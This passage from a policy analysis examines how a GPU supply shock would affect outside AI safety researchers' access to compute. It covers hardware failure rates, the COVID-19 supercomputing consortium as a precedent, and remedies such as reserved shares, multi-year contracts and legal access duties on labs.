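| Cloud credits | Fewer hours | *Often no GPU to rent* | *No direct effect* | Google can revoke awards |
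| API credits and lab-hosted access | Depends on token prices | *Tighter limits on use* | *No direct effect* | Access ends |
| Cash grants | Fewer hours, unless a contract fixes the price | *Few GPUs to rent* | *No direct effect* | *Smaller funds, where companies contribute* |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | *No change until the Oracle contract ends* | *Slow loss, and a risk at renewal* | *No direct effect* | *Little effect, since the center appears to pay for its machines* |
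| NDIF | Still free | *Largest models depend on one server* | *Exposed, because it runs on a public machine* | *Keeps the models it already holds* |

### Hours and money when prices rise

As in 2026, a price rise would reduce what awards in money can buy but would not reduce awards in hours. Users of the Center for AI Safety's cluster pay nothing, so the center would pay the increase. If Oracle doubled its price at renewal and the center's budget stayed the same, the cluster would shrink from 256 GPUs to 128. The center has not published when its contract ends.

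API credits held up well in 2026 because tokens got cheaper while GPU rents rose. Newer, faster chips probably explain part of the drop in token prices. In a supply shock those chips would stop arriving, so researchers shouldn't count on prices continuing to fall.

An award of compute hours protects only the people who already have one. Teams that could no longer afford to rent would apply for free machines, so each new round would have more applicants for the same hours. AIRR has little spare capacity for them. Salmon reports that its evaluation found early signs that capacity was limiting use even while chip output was growing.

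### How fast installed chips wear out

If a machine starts with *N* chips and each year loses a share *r* of those remaining, without replacements, it has *N*(1 − *r*)^*t* left after *t* years. At an assumed loss of 5% a year, Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs would fall to about 4,670 after three years. Its yearly maximum would drop from 47.7 million GPU hours to 40.9 million.

Measured failure rates vary widely, partly because operators count different things as failures. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Tom's Hardware converts this into an annual failure rate of about 9%.

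Some GPUs still work after an interruption. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults during training, separates faults that only stop a job from those that leave hardware unusable until someone resets, repairs or replaces it. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In another study, which used 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73%. If those shares applied to Meta's 9%, between 2.4% and 7% of GPUs a year would need at least a reset. The range is rough because the two studies may also have counted faults outside the GPUs.

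Meta's experience on a larger cluster suggests a rate near the lower end. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Faults in GPU memory or computing units caused about 30% of them. Assuming eight GPUs per server, these faults would affect roughly 3% of GPUs a year, though again some of the chips would have returned to service.

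The longest record comes from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years until 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses cleaned records of 19,319 Titan GPUs, of which 4,220, or 22%, had at least one serious failure. That is about 3.5% a year if every GPU served for the full seven years, and more if many served for less. GPUs at the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, so the failure rate depends on the installation as well as the chip.

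*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a much higher failure rate from the same machine. It uses an average time to failure of 2.8 years to conclude that about 30% of chips fail each year. At that rate, nearly nine in ten of Titan's GPUs would have failed in seven years, which is hard to reconcile with the 22% recorded. The 2.8-year average probably leaves out the GPUs that never failed.

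The 5% assumption is therefore reasonable for GPUs, but servers also need working memory, power supplies and network parts. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month on its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of the failures needed vendor repair. If nobody could repair anything, a cluster would lose between 22% and 46% of its hardware in a year. That is an extreme case, because technicians can fix many faults or take parts from broken servers, but it suggests that a shortage of spare parts could do more damage than GPU failures.

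Scattered failures also leave many servers incomplete. Each Isambard-AI server has four GPUs, so if 14% of the GPUs had failed at random after three years, only 54% of the servers would still have all four working. Teams that need whole servers would lose far more than 14% of their capacity unless technicians could move working GPUs between machines. Teams that need only one GPU would hardly be affected.

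Large jobs need spare GPUs even when repairs go normally. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, the Illinois supercomputer that hosts NDIF. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, though one fault kept a server out of use for 23 hours. For larger systems, the researchers estimated that operators would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cope with failures.

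Working chips can also become obsolete. An analyst cited by Fortune (2026) estimates that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, although large cloud companies spread its cost over five or six. In a supply shock, fewer new chips would compete with old ones, so the old ones would keep their value for longer. University clusters and ageing public machines would remain useful, but their owners would have more reason to rent them out.

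Growth in demand would probably hurt outside researchers more than hardware wear would. If a machine lost 5% of its chips and the number of applicants doubled, the average applicant's share would fall by just over half, almost entirely because of the extra applicants. A year without deliveries would also delay AIRR's planned expansion while its existing machines filled up.

### What happened when supercomputers turned to COVID-19

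In March 2020, US agencies, companies and universities opened their supercomputers to COVID-19 research, and the first project started about two weeks after the first discussions. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports that IBM and others began exploring the idea on 11 March and that IBM approached the White House on 17 March. The consortium's website opened on 23 March, and the first project started on 26 March.

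The consortium could move this quickly because it used an application system that NSF already funded and because its members signed no formal agreements with one another. They only stated that they would provide computing for free and at their own risk. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), reviewers met every day at 11 a.m. and a second committee assigned machines that afternoon. Some researchers could start the next morning. By comparison, a full NAIRR proposal in 2025 could take three months to get a decision.

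The consortium began with more than 300 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Within months it had 43 members, more than 600 petaflops and over 50,000 GPUs. These figures are totals for the machines that members made accessible, but COVID-19 projects used only part of the machines' time.

Nobody knows how much time other users lost in total, because the consortium had no common system for recording use. At one centre, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which now helps to run NAIRR, about 30% of the time on the Frontera supercomputer was going to COVID-19 work in spring 2020. The centre's director, Dan Stanzione, told The Next Platform, a technology news site, that these projects had higher priority and were "stretching out the queues for everybody else". He expected the centre to stop crowding out other fields in about two months.

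Stanzione's figures imply that COVID-19 projects used at least 26% of Frontera's capacity in April. They used 1.5 million server-hours, and the machine's roughly 8,000 servers could supply 5.8 million in a month.

The burden was much lighter at NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre. In 2020, NERSC contributed 200 million hours to COVID-19 research, and its users consumed 9 billion processor hours. If both figures use the same unit, the COVID-19 contribution was equal to about 2% of usage. The effect on an ordinary researcher therefore depended heavily on which machine they used, which is a reason for safety groups to hold accounts at more than one centre.

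Frontera's users eventually got some relief when NSF and Dell's philanthropic arm paid to expand the machine. The Federal Laboratory Consortium announced the expansion that November in *NSF funds help expand Frontera to support COVID-19, hurricane research* (2020). In a supply shock, a funder with the same money might be unable to buy chips.

### Who would lose time if it happened again

UKRI already has written authority to pause AIRR projects for urgent national requirements. The computing centres that host NAIRR's main public machines, in Illinois, Indiana, Texas, Pittsburgh and San Diego, all belonged to the COVID-19 consortium, and they could probably change their priorities as quickly again. That would also affect NDIF's users, because the service runs on the Illinois machine.

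Universities may also offer their own machines, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute did in 2020. A university-owned cluster therefore protects researchers from a government order but not from a decision by the university.

Scheduling priority matters most when a machine is full. If an urgent project needs 1,000 of Isambard-AI's GPUs when the machine is 60% busy, about 2,200 GPUs are idle and nobody has to stop. If the machine is full, the project takes 18% of the capacity from other users. If half of those users are also protected, the rest lose 37% of their time. A supply shock would fill the machines, so the same priority rule would take more time from other users than it did before the shock.

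A two-month disruption like the one Stanzione expected would use up most of a three-month Gateway award but only a small part of a three-year fellowship. UKRI lets its fellows revise their requests once a year, so they have a better chance of making up lost time than a team with a short award.

Brase and colleagues counted more than 100 consortium projects, with some clear successes, but judged that the work closest to patient care had been less successful. They suggest that limited access to patient data, weak links with front-line medical staff and less experience with supercomputers contributed to the weaker results.

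Safety researchers might gain from an order if the emergency involved AI. After a serious incident, a government could assign public machines to teams that study how models misbehave. The COVID-19 experience suggests that these teams would need working code, experience on large machines and access to the relevant data before the emergency began.

Governments can also change who controls a public machine when there is no emergency. In February 2026, NSF announced that it would transfer a supercomputer in Wyoming from the National Center for Atmospheric Research to an operator it did not name. About 2,000 climate and weather scientists used the machine, and some said they didn't know whether they could continue (Niiler, 2026, *Climate supercomputer is getting new bosses. It's not clear who*). NSF said it was working to keep the machine running without interruption, but even if it succeeded,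 the announcement made it harder for those scientists to plan.

### If companies stop giving

NAIRR would lose its donated clouds and model access, but its public machines would remain. The donated GPU time whose size has been disclosed is modest compared with what those machines can supply. Voltage Park's one million H100 hours equal about 8% of what NAIRR's H100-class public machines could supply in one year.

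Donated access to closed models would be harder to replace, because public machines can't run them. Researchers could pay for API access if the company still sold it to them. Studies that need access to a model's internals or exemptions from usage policies would have to stop.

If companies stopped publishing open-weight models, NDIF could keep the ones it has already downloaded, but its users would be studying increasingly outdated models.

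In 2020, IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft increased their support by helping to found the COVID-19 consortium and giving computing away. This weakens the claim that companies always withdraw support when conditions get worse. But cloud companies could still buy chips during the pandemic. In a supply shock, they might not be able to replace the capacity they gave away.

### Could outside researchers lose hours and still gain on the labs?

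A supply shock would reduce outside researchers' compute, but it might also stop frontier labs from growing, which could leave a smaller gap between them than a normal year would. Suppose the labs start with 100 units of compute and outside researchers with one. In a normal year, the labs grow to 200 and the outside researchers to 1.2, so the labs have about 167 times as much. In a supply shock, the labs stay at 100 and the outside researchers fall to 0.8, so the labs have 125 times as much.

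The number of GPU hours a team gets determines whether it can run an experiment at all. If a team no longer has enough hours to train a model from scratch, a pause in OpenAI's expansion doesn't help it. The gap between the team's compute and that of labs such as OpenAI affects how useful the experiment is, because findings from a 70-billion-parameter model are more likely to apply to the labs' models if those models haven't grown much. Labs could still improve their models without new chips, for example through better training methods, so a smaller gap in compute wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap in capability.

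The example also assumes that the labs can't take capacity from anyone else. They would probably try, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it leased Colossus 1. With no new chips to buy, renting existing ones would be the quickest way for a lab to add capacity.

If the labs rented another 30 units, they would have 130. Outside researchers would then need to keep at least 0.78 of their original unit to be no further behind the labs than in a normal year. Those who depend on renting might keep almost nothing and fall behind faster than in a normal year. Researchers on public machines could stay above 0.78, in which case they would fall behind more slowly.

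Labs probably couldn't rent every GPU. Other companies have long contracts that they may not want to sell, and public machines are not for rent. Training a large model also requires many GPUs in one place, so a few servers at a small provider are less attractive to a lab. If Elon Musk was right that rents for small clusters were falling in November 2026 while rents for large ones rose, small customers may still find GPUs that labs don't want. In a severe shock, however, labs could use those scattered GPUs to answer customers' requests and keep their large clusters for training.

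This makes public machines more valuable to safety research during a supply shock, but also more tempting to a government that wants more computing power for itself or for the companies it supports.

### Remedies, with their costs

The most direct remedy is to reserve part of a public machine for outside safety researchers. Two per cent of Isambard-AI would be about 950,000 GPU hours a year, enough for 95 full Gateway awards and worth $2.2 million at the March 2026 contract price. NERSC similarly set aside up to 1.25 million server-hours on its Cori supercomputer for COVID-19 research in 2020, with queues that allowed quick starts. UKRI has also reserved hours for its Turing fellows, and can move unneeded hours from one fellow to another.

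A reserved share would leave less compute for researchers in other fields, who could fairly ask why safety should come before medicine or climate science. The organisers would also have to decide what counts as safety research, as the Center for AI Safety already does when it excludes work on general capabilities. The share would offer little protection in an emergency if UKRI could still pause it, so the terms would need to exempt it from pauses or guarantee that researchers get the lost hours back within a fixed time.

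Groups that rent GPUs could sign multi-year contracts, which would protect them from price rises and give them a claim to a particular machine. At $2.35 an hour per GPU, one server with eight H100s would cost about $494,000 for three years. A provider that wanted 20% in advance would ask for nearly $99,000.

The main objection is that prices can fall. If they dropped by 45% soon after the group signed, as Amazon's prices for some chips had done by 2025, the group would overpay by about $222,000 over three years. Few small groups could take that risk, and many have grants that last only a year. A large donor could sign the contract and share the server among several groups, but the donor would then decide who used it.

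Funders could also award hours instead of money. An award of 50,000 H100 hours would have cost a funder $85,000 at the October 2025 price and $117,500 five months later. For 60 such awards, the difference would be almost $2 million. A funder would have to keep a reserve for price increases and would probably support fewer projects. That may still be better than giving every team a budget that runs out partway through its experiments.

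A funder that promises researchers GPU hours without a supplier contract can't provide them when there are no GPUs to rent. The award also has to name the type of chip, since an hour on an A100 provides less computing than an hour on an H100. Promising hours works best together with a multi-year contract, which also limits the funder's exposure to price rises.

Pooling machines across countries would protect researchers from the loss of any one machine. If five centres of equal size shared their users and one government took over its centre, each user would lose about 20% of their computing time, instead of one group losing everything. The COVID-19 consortium had members in Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Sweden, and British regional machines added 20 petaflops, according to UKRI. European countries ran a similar scheme through PRACE, a partnership of supercomputing centres. PRACE had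 planned a fast-track programme for crises long before the pandemic (Medical Xpress, 2021).

NSF is paying $7 million a year for NAIRR's operations centre, which handles coordination within one country. An international pool would also need common accounts and rules on who may use which machine. Under NAIRR's current rules, for example, a British group couldn't simply move its work to NAIRR.

A more serious objection is that a global supply shock would affect every member at once. Governments shared machines in 2020 to fight a common threat, but in a chip shortage they would compete for the same hardware, and each might keep its own machines for domestic users. A pool is therefore better protection against a local fire, funding cut or government order than against a worldwide fall in chip supply. Members could strengthen the pool by agreeing in advance on a minimum share for foreign users,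 although a government could still break the agreement in an emergency.

Brase and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for the United States, a National Strategic Computing Reserve. Companies, universities and government centres would agree in advance what computing they would provide in a crisis, possibly for payment, and would practise providing it. The reserve would let the government redirect machines even faster, so it could make outside safety researchers' access less secure unless existing users were protected.

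The last remedy is to require frontier labs by law to give outside researchers computing time and access to models. If a lab with as many GPUs as Colossus 1 had to provide 0.1% of them, researchers would get about 220 GPUs, nearly as many as the Center for AI Safety's whole cluster. At $2.35 per GPU per hour, the lab would lose about $4.5 million a year in rent. Its staff would also have to check experiments, protect the weights and support users.

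Of the five remedies, only this one could open closed models to researchers whom the companies did not choose. It would also apply during a shortage, when a voluntary programme would be most likely to shrink. The main objection is security, since wider access to internals gives more people a chance to steal the weights or learn how to remove safeguards. Researchers would also work on machines controlled by the companies they were investigating. A lab short of GPUs could meet a vague duty by offering an ordinary API account, so the law would have to specify the level of access and the number of hours. An independent body would need to choose the researchers and settle disputes so that the lab could not refuse the studies most likely to embarrass it.
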